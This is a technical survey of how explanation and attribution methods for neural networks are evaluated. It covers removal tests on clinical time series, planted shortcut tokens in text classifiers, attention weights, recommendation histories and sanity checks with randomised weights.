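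Suppose a network predicts that a patient's risk of death is 0.60. A high lactate reading raises that risk by 0.30, and a normal blood pressure reading lowers it by 0.25. One method ranks these two readings first, correctly identifying the strongest influences on the prediction. But removing both lowers the risk only to 0.55, because their effects mostly cancel. Another method picks two minor readings that each raise the risk by 0.04, and removing those lowers it to 0.52. The usual test scores the second method higher because removing its readings changes the prediction by 0.08 rather than 0.05.

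Jang and colleagues instead remove the cells one at a time, in order of absolute score, and add up the changes. Let xₖ be the input after the top k cells have gone, and F the list of class probabilities. The cumulative prediction difference is

CPD = Σ ‖F(xₖ) − F(xₖ₊₁)‖₁, for k from 0 to K − 1

where the bars mean the sum of the absolute changes in all the class probabilities. With two classes, the probability of survival falls by as much as the probability of death rises, so each change counts twice. The lactate and blood pressure readings score 2 · (0.30 + 0.25) = 1.10, and the two minor readings score 2 · (0.04 + 0.04) = 0.16. A companion measure, cumulative prediction preservation, removes the lowest-scoring cells first, and a good method should change the prediction little.

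Jang and colleagues applied both kinds of test to a small recurrent network that predicts death in hospital. The data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, and covered 22,988 stays with 32 variables over 48 hours. The table includes three recent methods, Extrmask, ContraLSP and TimeX++, and the researchers' own method, TIMING. A low percentage and a high CPD are meant to indicate a good attribution.

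| Method | Predictions unchanged after removing the top 10% at once | CPD over 50 removals |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, signed | 85.5% | 0.248 |
| Extrmask | 93.0% | 0.204 |
| Integrated gradients, unsigned | 97.4% | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 97.5% | 0.366 |
| ContraLSP | 98.1% | 0.013 |
| TimeX++ | 99.1% | 0.027 |

The signed and unsigned versions of integrated gradients use identical scores, but the signed version removes the cells with the most positive scores first, while the unsigned version removes those with the largest absolute scores first. Switching from signed to unsigned is alone enough to move integrated gradients from first place on the older test to well behind Extrmask. This is strong evidence that the older test rewards methods for choosing cells that push the prediction in the same direction. Jang and colleagues also found that methods like Extrmask tended to give zero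 importance to readings that counted against the prediction.

The numbers are modest. A CPD of 0.342 means the predicted risk of death changed by a total of 0.17 over 50 removals, or about a third of a percentage point per removal.

Jang and colleagues acknowledge that CPD has a weakness of its own, because a method could raise its score by alternating between positive and negative cells. Suppose a patient's log-odds of death are 0, with two readings that each add 2 and two that each subtract 2. Removing the readings that raise the risk first takes the log-odds from 0 to −2, −4, −2 and back to 0, which gives a CPD of 1.93. Alternating between the same readings takes them from 0 to −2, 0, −2 and 0, which gives a CPD of 3.05, because the log-odds stay nearer to zero, where the probability changes most for a given change in log-odds. Jang and colleagues therefore advise against using the signs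 to decide the order of removal.

### Keeping parts of the record intact

Integrated gradients usually start from a grid of zeros in this setting, so halfway along the path every reading in the record is half its real value. Jang and colleagues object that this halved record may be unlike any patient's record in the training data. They also object that, because all the readings scale together, the path never shows what happens when the relation between earlier and later readings breaks down.

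TIMING addresses both by keeping random stretches of the record at their real values:

1. At each point on the path, choose 50 random segments. Each covers one variable for 10 to 48 consecutive hours, and segments may overlap.
2. Keep the readings in those segments at their real values, and multiply all the others by α, as integrated gradients do.
3. Compute the gradient, but ignore it for the readings in the segments.
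4. For each reading, average the gradients from the points where it was not in a segment, and multiply by its value.

With these settings, the segments cover more than half of the grid on average, so the altered records stay closer to the real one. The altered records may still be unrealistic, because a variable can jump from half its value to its full value where a segment begins. Jang and colleagues didn't measure how realistic the records were, and relied instead on the improvement in CPD.

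That improvement was small on the hospital data, from 0.342 to 0.366, each with a standard error of 0.021. Keeping random individual readings instead of whole segments reached at most 0.354, so about half of the gain came from keeping any real values at all. The gain was much larger on simulated data from a boiler, where CPD rose from 0.75 to 1.58. However, TIMING's scores no longer satisfy completeness.

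The test also replaced the removed readings with zeros, which favours methods that measure contributions from zero. When Jang and colleagues replaced 10 per cent of the hospital readings with averages instead, TIMING scored 0.250, integrated gradients 0.243 and Extrmask 0.154. Integrated gradients still led Extrmask, but TIMING's advantage over integrated gradients almost disappeared.

The ranking of methods changed again on synthetic data. In one dataset with three variables, a hidden state switched over time and determined which variable affected the label. Extrmask and ContraLSP were best at finding that variable, but TIMING and integrated gradients had higher CPDs, which measure how the network responds to removals rather than how the data was generated.

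### Other hospital comparisons

Integrated gradients also did well in a test that removes features together, so their good results don't depend on CPD. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used MIMIC-IV, a newer hospital database, to train networks to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes), with three networks for each task. They scored each method by how much the prediction changed when they removed the features the method marked as relevant, and how little it changed when they removed the rest.

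Integrated gradients beat LIME and a random ranking in all nine combinations of network and task, DeepLIFT in eight and Kernel SHAP in seven. DeepLIFT and LIME each did worse than the random ranking in three combinations. A method that weights a network's attention maps by their gradients beat integrated gradients in four of the six combinations where it applied and was about 15 times faster. Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining all 137,778 cases in the mortality task would take 300 hours with Kernel SHAP and 64 with LIME.

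A method that does well on removal tests may do poorly on other measures. In *Don't Get Me Wrong*, Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022) scored nine attribution methods for time series on six measures, including faithfulness, stability within a class, and whether randomising the network changed the attribution. The six measures were largely unrelated, and no method was consistently best on all of them. Löffler and colleagues also warn that a removal test favours methods whose calculation resembles the test. For example, a test that removes a continuous stretch of time favours methods that mark continuous stretches.

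There is still no agreed way to remove a reading. In November 2026, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, compared methods on both MIMIC databases, including integrated gradients and the rescaling that Ismail and colleagues had proposed six years earlier. They removed readings in three ways:

- They deleted the reading from the record.
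- They replaced it with the median value of that variable in the training data.
- They replaced it with the patient's own nearest reading of the same variable.

They prefer the last option because it gives the most realistic record, but it also changes what the test measures. If a patient's heart rate was 180 at ten o'clock and 179 at eleven, replacing one with the other hardly affects the prediction, even if the high heart rate was the main reason for it. Replacing it with the median could change the prediction a lot.

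Yeo and colleagues also object to scoring every cell separately, because doctors think in patterns that span several hours and variables. Their method learns such patterns from the network's internal representation of each patient, then selects the ones that drive a prediction. It had the best removal score under the nearest-reading test for four of the five networks they studied.

### Two forecasts that agree on all real data

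Consecutive readings of the same variable tend to be similar, which statisticians call autocorrelation. It can make a model's reliance on one reading impossible to distinguish, from its predictions on real data, from reliance on another. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026), a preprint from July, gives an extreme example with one variable and two time steps. In all the data, the second reading is a fixed multiple of the first:

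x₂ = δ·x₁

Two functions forecast the next reading:

f = β·x₂

g = β·x₂ + γ·(x₂ − δ·x₁)

The bracket in g is zero for every real input, so f and g always make the same forecast. Their gradients differ:

gradient of f = (0, β)

gradient of g = (−γδ, β + γ)

For example, let β = 1 and γ = δ = 0.5, so that g = 1.5·x₂ − 0.25·x₁. If x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, both functions forecast 1. If x₁ rises to 3, then x₂ rises to 1.5 and both forecast 1.5. But the slope for x₁ is 0 in f and −0.25 in g. The DNA example also had a term that was zero whenever the four numbers at a position summed to 1.

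Integrated gradients with a zero baseline also give x₁ different scores, 0 for f and −0.5 for g. The scores differ because the partial derivative with respect to x₁ holds x₂ fixed, so it measures the effect of a change that never occurs in the data. A better path would not fix this, since every point on the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) is already realistic, satisfying x₂ = 0.5·x₁.

The preprint tests the methods on a third function as well:

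h = β·x₂ + γ·x₁

For h, the data include random noise, x₂ = δ·x₁ + ε, so the first reading has an effect of its own. The table shows each method's average absolute score for x₁. It includes three methods designed for time series. FIT and WinIT replace a reading with a realistic value from a learned model of the data, and Dynamask learns which readings it can blur without affecting the prediction.

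| Method | f | h | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct score, according to the preprint | 0 | above 0 | 0 |
| Plain gradient | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The gradient's scores match the algebra if γ and δ are both 0.5, as in the example above. Integrated gradients multiplies each slope by the reading's distance from zero, which averages 0.8 for a standard normal variable, so its average scores are 0.40 and 0.20.

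FIT, WinIT and Dynamask all assign zero attribution to x₁ in g, and the preprint treats them as the most promising methods for that reason. FIT and WinIT also assign zero to x₁ in h, where it has a real effect, so a method that always returned zero would have matched their results exactly.

Under the preprint's standard for a correct attribution, models that agree on all real data must receive the same attributions, and an input must score zero if it has no influence once the other inputs are known. In the example without noise, x₂ can be worked out from x₁, so both readings must score zero, although the forecast depends entirely on them. The preprint nevertheless shows x₂ as a direct influence and x₁ as none. Behaviour on real data can't justify that choice, because βδ·x₁ makes the same forecasts as β·x₂.

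If noise makes x₂ only approximately equal to δ·x₁, then f and g make slightly different forecasts, and x₁ does influence g once x₂ is known. By the preprint's definition, the score of x₁ for g should then be above zero, however small the noise is. Hospital measurements always contain some noise, so a nonzero gradient for x₁ would not be a false positive, but it could still greatly exaggerate how much x₁ affects the forecasts for real patients.

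### The model or its use on real inputs

The functions f and g differ on other inputs. If a faulty sensor records x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, f forecasts 3 and g forecasts 4. An engineer who wants to know how the system responds to faulty sensors needs that difference, and the gradient shows it. A doctor who wants to know what drove the forecasts for real patients may have no reason to distinguish between f and g. Whether the gradient is wrong depends on which of these questions the explanation is meant to answer.

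Chen, Janizek and colleagues addressed the same dispute about SHAP earlier, in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). They argue for using marginal SHAP to answer questions about the model and conditional SHAP to answer questions about the data. In their linear model of death within five years, conditional SHAP gave credit to body mass index, which the model didn't use, just as it credits education in a model that uses only income. Crediting unused variables in this way could help an auditor find a protected characteristic that a model relies on indirectly.

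They illustrate the choice with two experiments. In the first, they trained a logistic regression on loan records and replaced each applicant's top-ranked features with average values. The predicted risk of default fell much more when the features were ranked by marginal SHAP than by conditional SHAP. This was almost guaranteed, because a feature's marginal SHAP score in a linear model is exactly the change in log-odds from replacing that feature with its average.

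In the second, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, using real gene measurements from leukaemia patients. They fitted a regression that tends to select one gene from each correlated group. Conditional SHAP found more of the 40 genes than marginal SHAP because it also assigned importance to genes the regression had not selected. Chen and colleagues point out that biologists can get a similar benefit by choosing a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes and then explaining that model with marginal SHAP.

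*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) shows why conditional SHAP scores describe the data. As a model's predictions approach the true probability of each outcome, its conditional SHAP scores approach a description of how the features relate to the outcome. Any two models that predict the true probabilities get the same scores, even if they compute their predictions differently.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes one intermediate version, which changes features as marginal SHAP does but counts only the results that look like real data. In one experiment, several models had zero error on the test data but behaved differently elsewhere. The marginal scores varied with that behaviour, while the restricted scores stayed stable. According to the paper, however, the restricted scores measure causal effects less accurately.

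When two explanations conflict, Sarpong and Commey think it is usually ill-posed to ask which is correct, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. That is too pessimistic if the user can say what the explanation is for. The engineer testing sensor faults and the doctor reviewing real patients have different questions, and a method can be good or bad for answering either one.

### Regenerating part of a heartbeat

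*GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a way to remove parts of a signal while keeping it realistic. The method divides the signal into regions that experts recognise, such as the waves of a heartbeat on an electrocardiogram (ECG). It describes each region by a few features, such as height and slope. To remove a region, it draws new values for those features from reference data and generates a new stretch of signal that joins smoothly with the rest. It then divides the prediction among the regions with Owen values, a form of Shapley values for features that belong to groups.

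The explanations can also include patient information that doesn't change over time, which an attribution limited to the signal would miss. In a network that detects thickening of the heart muscle, age had a higher average attribution score than any part of the heartbeat, and ranked first for 25 of 40 heartbeats.

Menadjiev and colleagues compared GRAIL with 12 versions of existing methods on six kinds of data. They tested each attribution under two kinds of removal, one that regenerates a region realistically and a cruder one that can leave an unrealistic signal. The score is the rank correlation between the importance a method gives to each part and how much the prediction changes when that part is removed:

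| Method | Synthetic, realistic | Synthetic, crude | ECG, realistic | ECG, crude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 0.87 | −0.18 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.29 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Kernel SHAP | −0.23 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.48 |

On the synthetic data, the ranking reverses depending on how the test removes regions. GRAIL does best when the test regenerates them the way GRAIL does, and integrated gradients do best under the cruder test. Menadjiev and colleagues acknowledge that the first test favours GRAIL, and report both scores for that reason. They write that GRAIL still wins on real data under the cruder test, but in their results other methods beat it on every real dataset under that test. The ECG results are more encouraging than the synthetic ones, since all three methods have positive correlations under both tests.

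A realistic test also depends on the quality of its generator. Menadjiev and colleagues checked whether real values fell within the generator's predicted ranges as often as they should, and found that its uncertainty was poorly calibrated, including on the data where GRAIL scored best.

GRAIL also doesn't ensure that the regions fit together. By default, it draws a missing region's features independently of the remaining regions. Menadjiev and colleagues tried a version that accounts for known features, but the scores for whole regions didn't change, because that version uses only features from the same region. A heartbeat could therefore combine two waves that are each realistic but never occur together. If a network compared those waves, as g compares x₁ and x₂, GRAIL's scores could still depend on how the network responds to heartbeats that no patient has.

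## Texts and viewing histories: inputs with no fixed columns

Every patient's grid has a row for heart rate, but a position in a text has no fixed meaning. The seventh word of one film review may be "not" and the seventh word of the next may be "the". If an analyst averages attributions by position, as they would by column in a table, the result for position 7 does not describe the importance of either word.

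The closest thing to a column in a text is a word. We can average a word's attribution scores over all its occurrences, or average over a concept such as negation or city names, but the meaning still changes with context. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, show a hostile film review in which the decisive phrase is "very little positive". An average score for "positive" would combine this review with others that use the word as praise.

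### From a vector to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one by an embedding, a learned vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers that mean little individually. The gradient has one entry for each of them, so the analyst has to reduce a long list of slopes to one score per token. If v is the embedding and g the gradient, the usual choices are:

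- the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute values in g
- the L2 norm, which is the length of g (the square root of the sum of squares)
- the mean of the entries in g
- the dot product, g · v, which is gradient × input summed over the vector

Two invented tokens with two-number embeddings show how much the choice matters:

| | "dull" | "film" |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Gradient | (0.5, −1) | (0.3, 0.3) |
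| L1 norm | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| L2 norm | 1.12 | 0.42 |
| Mean | −0.25 | 0.3 |
| Dot product | 0 | 0.9 |

"Dull" matters more by either norm, but not at all by the dot product. The L2 norm measures sensitivity, since it is the slope in the steepest direction. The dot product estimates a contribution, which is how much the output would change if zeros replaced the embedding. The mean is hard to justify, because positive and negative slopes cancel and the numbers in an embedding have no common meaning.

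As in a table, the slopes depend on the scale of the numbers, and the contributions depend on where zero is. An embedding's scale and zero point are arbitrary, because the next layer could undo any rescaling or shift and leave the predictions unchanged.

### Planted words that decide the label

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of such a conflict from a real film review classifier. In one sentence, the token "eastwood" had the highest score by L2 norm, the lowest by dot product and by LIME, and a middling one by integrated gradients. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on actors' names would not know what to conclude from these scores.

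To find out which methods to trust, they planted words that decided the label:

1. Invent tokens that appear nowhere in the data, such as #0 and #1.
2. Insert them into copies of ordinary texts and set the labels by a rule. These copies make the dataset 20 per cent larger.
3. Train one network on the mixed data and another on the original data.
4. Check that the first network labels the planted texts correctly and the second does no better than chance.
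5. Compute attributions for the first network, and count how many of the planted tokens rank at the top.

They used three rules. In the first, a single token determined the label. In the second, that token counted only if another special token was also present. In the third, both #0 and #1 appeared, and whichever came first determined the label. For the two-token rules, they also inserted one of the tokens alone into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, to encourage the network to learn the whole rule.

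The networks were BERT, an early transformer, and an LSTM, an older design that reads a text word by word. Trained on the mixed data, they labelled at least 99.7 per cent of the planted texts correctly, against 50 per cent for networks trained on the original data. The table shows precision, the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted ones, on long film reviews from IMDb:

| Method | LSTM: one token | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered pair | BERT: one token | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered pair |
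|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Dot product | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

For BERT, the L2 norm had a precision of at least 0.99 in seven of nine combinations of dataset and rule. For the LSTM, it typically found only one of the two tokens in a pair. Success on the easiest rule did not reliably predict success on the others, since the dot product's score fell from 1.00 to 0.35 on the same kind of network.

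Details that papers often leave out also had large effects. The integrated gradients in the table use a "mask" token as BERT's baseline. With a padding token instead, precision on the one-token rule fell from 0.99 to 0.28. Another team found single planted words only 12 to 13 per cent of the time, which Bastings and colleagues attribute to that team's averaging of the gradient's entries.

The researchers don't explain why the dot product did so badly on BERT, but a likely reason is that BERT standardises the sum of a token's embeddings before doing anything else with it. If they took gradients just before that step, making the summed vector longer or shorter would not change the output, so the dot product would be almost exactly zero for every token. The ranking would then depend on tiny residual values. This would also explain why integrated gradients from a zero baseline had exactly the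 same precision as the dot product in all nine combinations.

### What a planted word can prove

A method that misses the single planted token has clearly failed, because nothing else in those texts predicts the label and the network labels them correctly. The two-token results are harder to interpret. Every planted test text contained both tokens, so a network that ignored the second token of the "in context" rule would also have labelled them all correctly. The lone tokens in the training data discouraged the network from ignoring the second token, but the accuracy checks could not detect whether it did. Some of the LSTM's scores near 0.5 could therefore reflect a network that relied mainly on one token.

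A method that finds the planted token can detect that kind of signal in that network. Its scores could still be wrong for an ordinary review, where the opinion is spread over dozens of words that repeat, qualify or negate one another. A planted token has no synonyms, and the network learned its embedding only from the altered texts. Bastings and colleagues also limit their recommendation, advising the L2 norm for people who use BERT and want to know whether a simple combination of tokens decides the label.

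### Subjects and verbs

Grammar offers known answers without planted words. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the subject "keys" determines that the verb is "are" and not "is". Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, collected 29,000 real examples and explained the difference between each model's scores for the singular and plural verb. The table shows how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens, counting only sentences where the model chose the right verb:

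| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| Dot product | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

On BERT, the norm again did far better than the dot product. On the two Llama models, which are newer and larger, the norm barely beat guessing. AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to transformers, did well on all four models, although another method beat it on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the results differed so much between model families.

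The labels come from grammar, so they may not match the words the model used. In "These keys are", for example, the model could infer the plural from "These" as well as from "keys". The labels can also be wrong. Arras and colleagues found that an earlier benchmark had marked the first subject in each sentence, even when it belonged to a different verb. With the correct subjects marked, one method's score on GPT-2 rose from about 0.60 to 0.81.

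### The decisive example in a prompt

People often give a language model a few worked examples before the real question. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts in which only one example settled the rule. Turning "aa" into "aaaa" could mean adding two letters or doubling them, but turning "vvv" into "vvvvv" can only mean adding two. They added up the token scores for each of ten examples and checked whether the decisive example ranked in the top two, which would happen 20 per cent of the time by chance.

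Ye and colleagues tested six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on five such puzzles and a simple lookup task, after fine-tuning the models to solve them. The gradient norm usually beat the dot product and integrated gradients, and attention weights mostly failed. They suspect that halfway along the path used by integrated gradients, the altered prompt no longer describes the same task. By contrast, *GrAInS* (2025), which used attributions to pick the tokens for steering a model's behaviour, found integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it tested.

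Gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models. Asking the model to name the most helpful example worked better on larger models, but worse as the prompt grew longer.

Hiding one example at a time and measuring the change in the answer's probability worked best overall, but it missed many decisive examples. In one puzzle, the rule was either to copy the letter in a fixed position or to copy the odd one out. Without the decisive example, the smallest model was right 98 per cent of the time when the answer followed the first rule and 0.5 per cent when it followed the second. It evidently defaulted to the first rule, so hiding the example made little difference to the half of the questions that followed that rule.

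If hiding examples always worked for the other half and was no better than guessing for this half, the decisive example would rank in the top two about 60 per cent of the time, close to the actual figure of 58 per cent. Ye and colleagues treat this as a limitation of the method, but a low score seems right for an example that the model didn't need. Although the puzzle can't be solved without that example, the model would usually have given the same answer if it were hidden.

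It is harder to trace an answer to parts of the prompt when the model writes out its reasoning first. When a 27-billion-parameter model reasoned step by step about the adding-or-doubling puzzle, the gradient norm ranked the decisive example in the top two only 38 per cent of the time, and hiding tokens did so 17 per cent of the time. Hiding tokens assigned 82 per cent of the total score to the model's own reasoning. That is plausible, because the final answer can follow directly from the reasoning, but it does not show which part of the prompt shaped that reasoning.

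### Removing words from real texts

Without known answers, researchers go back to removal tests. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, replaced the embeddings of a Llama model's highest-scoring tokens with zeros, then tried keeping only those tokens. A good ranking should make the correct answer much less likely in the first case and preserve its probability in the second. The score is the difference between the two results, averaged over different numbers of tokens:

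| Method | Completing facts | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Plain gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Dot product | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Attention, averaged | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Layer-wise target propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Their own method, in the last row, passes the answer's output vector backwards through a simplified version of the network. The other methods did much better on passages, where one short stretch contains the answer, than on reviews, where the evidence is spread out. A method that finds a planted word may therefore not work on an ordinary review. As in the hospital tests, replacing inputs with zeros favours methods that measure contributions relative to zero.

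Removal tests can reward a method just for giving high scores. Huang and Chan examined a popular test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its score. On film reviews, the test kept an average of 80 words with random scores and 18 with integrated gradients. Random scores did better, 0.132 to 0.089, because the model received more of the review.

Huang and Chan correct this by raising each method's scores to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same share of words. On five tasks with a Llama model, all the methods then beat random scores on average when the test kept the important words, with averages of 0.459 to 0.505 against 0.427. Most of them had an advantage only when the test kept more than half of the words. When the test removed the important words from a Mistral model's input, random scores and integrated gradients tied at 0.499, and the best method reached only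 0.520.

A high removal score can also come from a few obvious words. *DMDIntel* (2026) reports that integrated gradients, applied to a dataset of hateful posts, picked out explicitly toxic words, whose removal sharply reduced accuracy, but often missed the context that implied hostility.

Removal doesn't have to mean zeros. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score a prompt token by

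A = log [ P(response | full prompt) / P(response | prompt with that token unknown) ]

The denominator averages over every token that could fill the gap, weighting each by its probability under the model in that context. This compares "dull" with other plausible words instead of with a vector that corresponds to no word. The paper tries the method on only seven prompts, so the method's faithfulness still needs testing.

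### Attention weights as explanations

Transformers combine information from different tokens by attention. To update one token's vector, an attention layer computes

o = Σ λᵢuᵢ

where uᵢ is the information from token i and the weights λᵢ are positive and sum to 1. The weights are cheap to obtain and easy to draw as a heatmap, so many people have read them as explanations.

A token's attention weight doesn't measure what the token contributes to the output. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.8 and its information would raise the output by 0.1 at full weight, while another has a weight of 0.2 and would raise it by 3. The first contributes 0.08 and the second 0.6, so the token with the smaller weight has the larger effect. The second token's weight would still be 0.2 if its information lowered the output. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) also warns that attention scores don't directly measure a token's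 causal influence.

Shilpika and colleagues summarise the debate that followed a 2019 paper in which Jain and Wallace found that attention weights often correlated weakly with other measures of importance, and that very different weights could produce similar predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the value of attention depends on what one means by an explanation and how one tests it. The newer results support both sides. Averaged attention beat integrated gradients on Jantsch and colleagues' passage questions, but it mostly failed to find Ye and colleagues' decisive examples.

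### Viewing histories

Recommendation systems that predict what someone will watch next also have inputs without fixed columns. Each past video or film has its own vector, and the item in position 7 differs from user to user. *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation* (Pandey, Katariya and colleagues, 2026) compared ten attribution methods on two public datasets, one of short videos and one of films. For short videos, the networks used the last 100 or 1,000 items to predict whether a user would watch the latest one for at least 18 seconds. For films, they used the last 200 to predict the next film.

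Blanking items could create off-distribution histories, so they trained two networks of each type. They explained the first, which had trained on complete histories, and tested the explanations on the second, which had trained with a random 5 per cent of items replaced by zeros. The test had four steps:

1. Rank the items in a history by their attribution in the first network.
2. Divide them into 20 groups, from highest to lowest.
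3. Blank one group at a time and record the second network's probability for the target, averaged over all test histories.
4. Compute the correlation between the groups' average attributions and these probabilities.

Blanking important items should lower the probability, so a perfect score is −1. With a convolutional network, integrated gradients scored −0.97 on the shorter video histories, −0.91 on the longer ones and −0.95 on films.

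The test suits integrated gradients because their baseline was the same zero vector that the test used for blanking. Averaging over thousands of histories also lets errors for individual users cancel, so a correlation of −0.97 doesn't mean that each user's explanation was that accurate. And because the test measures the second network's response, it can't detect anything specific to the first network, which the attributions are meant to explain.

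The attention tracing method scored +0.93 on the shorter video histories with a standard transformer. Blanking the items with the most attention left the probability highest, so the ranking was almost exactly backwards. Attention may have gone mostly to items that carried little information, or to items that lowered the probability, and Pandey and colleagues' results don't show which. Weighting the attention by its gradient changed the score to −0.83, which suggests that attention tracing failed because it ignored how the output responds to each weight. It didn't fail consistently, though, since it scored −0.95 on films with the same type of network.

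The gradient-weighted version did worse on long histories, scoring −0.95 with 300 items but only −0.31 with 1,000. Pandey and colleagues attribute this to attention spreading more evenly as the history grows, which makes important items harder to distinguish.

They conclude that gradient-based methods are the most faithful, but they tested integrated gradients and similar methods only on the convolutional network and the attention-based methods only on transformers. The benchmark therefore can't show which kind of method would do better on the same network.

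Pandey and colleagues also averaged the scores by position, which makes sense here if positions are counted back from the present, because "the last ten films" means the same for every user. Integrated gradients gave the last ten films much more weight than earlier ones, but spread the weight evenly over video histories. When they averaged by item instead, they found almost no correlation between an item's popularity and its score. These averages describe only the size of the effect, because they reduced each item's attribution vector to its L2 norm, which discards the sign.

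## Networks with random weights: does the attribution reflect the model or the input?

A saliency method can produce different attributions for different film reviews or loan applicants without depending on the model. For example, a method could ignore the model and report the value in each column of an applicant's data as that column's score. To detect this failure, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues kept the input fixed and changed the network (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018).

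### Two tests on image classifiers

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests. The first replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down until no trained weights remain. The second shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it gets more than 95 per cent of them right. Shuffled labels have nothing to do with the images, so the network can only memorise them, and it classifies new images no better than chance. If a method gives nearly the same map for the original network and one of these networks, the map doesn't help explain what the original learned.

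Adebayo and colleagues used a large network for photographs and smaller ones for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The plain gradient changed substantially in both tests. So did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to mark coarse regions of an image. But guided backpropagation hardly changed when the weights became random. It computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero each time it passes back through a ReLU. For one bone X-ray, its map looked virtually the same for a trained network and a completely random one.

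For gradient × input and integrated gradients, the result depended on how the researchers measured similarity. They used four measures:

- the rank correlation between absolute scores
- the rank correlation between signed scores
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns in two images
- the correlation between the two maps' edge directions

The signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The other three measures showed much more similarity, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized.

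### Shared zeros and smooth maps

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied to an early version of this work in *A Note about*. They traced much of the similarity to pixels that score zero whatever the network does. Nearly 80 per cent of a typical digit image is black, and integrated gradients with a black baseline give every black pixel a score of zero. Two lists that share zeros in half their positions and have random positive numbers in the rest have a rank correlation above 0.8.

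When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation between the absolute values of the scores fell to about 0.4. They got almost the same figure, 0.42, by multiplying the image by random numbers, so the remaining similarity came from the image. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero.

Shared zeros could be an even bigger problem in tables. If 90 of the 104 columns in the Adult Income table are zero for some person, gradient × input gives those columns a score of zero under any network. If two networks then gave the other 14 columns random positive scores, the rank correlation between their scores across the row would still be about 0.99.

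Cosine similarity can also mislead because it is close to 1 whenever all the scores are positive and nearly equal, whatever their order. *qZACH-ViT* (July 2026) compared maps for 28 images before and after randomising all the weights. For the paper's own explanation method, the cosine similarity was 0.96, but the rank correlation was −0.16 and the highest-scoring tenths of the maps overlapped no more than expected by chance.

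Rank correlation isn't always the stricter measure, though. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), a new method's maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the original maps after the last three layers of a network were randomized, while SSIM fell to around 0.5. The earlier layers kept their trained weights, so some similarity was expected.

### A row with one extreme value

Gradient × input multiplies a slope, which depends on the weights, by a value that doesn't. Take a made-up linear credit score with five standardised columns, and an applicant whose savings are eight standard deviations above average:

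| | Income | Years in job | Debt | Savings | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.5 | −1 | 0.8 | 8 | −0.4 |
| Trained weight | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Trained weight × value | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.48 | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| Random weight | −0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Random weight × value | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0.72 | −4.0 | −0.12 |

Savings have the smallest trained weight but the largest absolute score under both sets of weights. If random weights were drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, savings would have the largest absolute score for this applicant about 89 per cent of the time.

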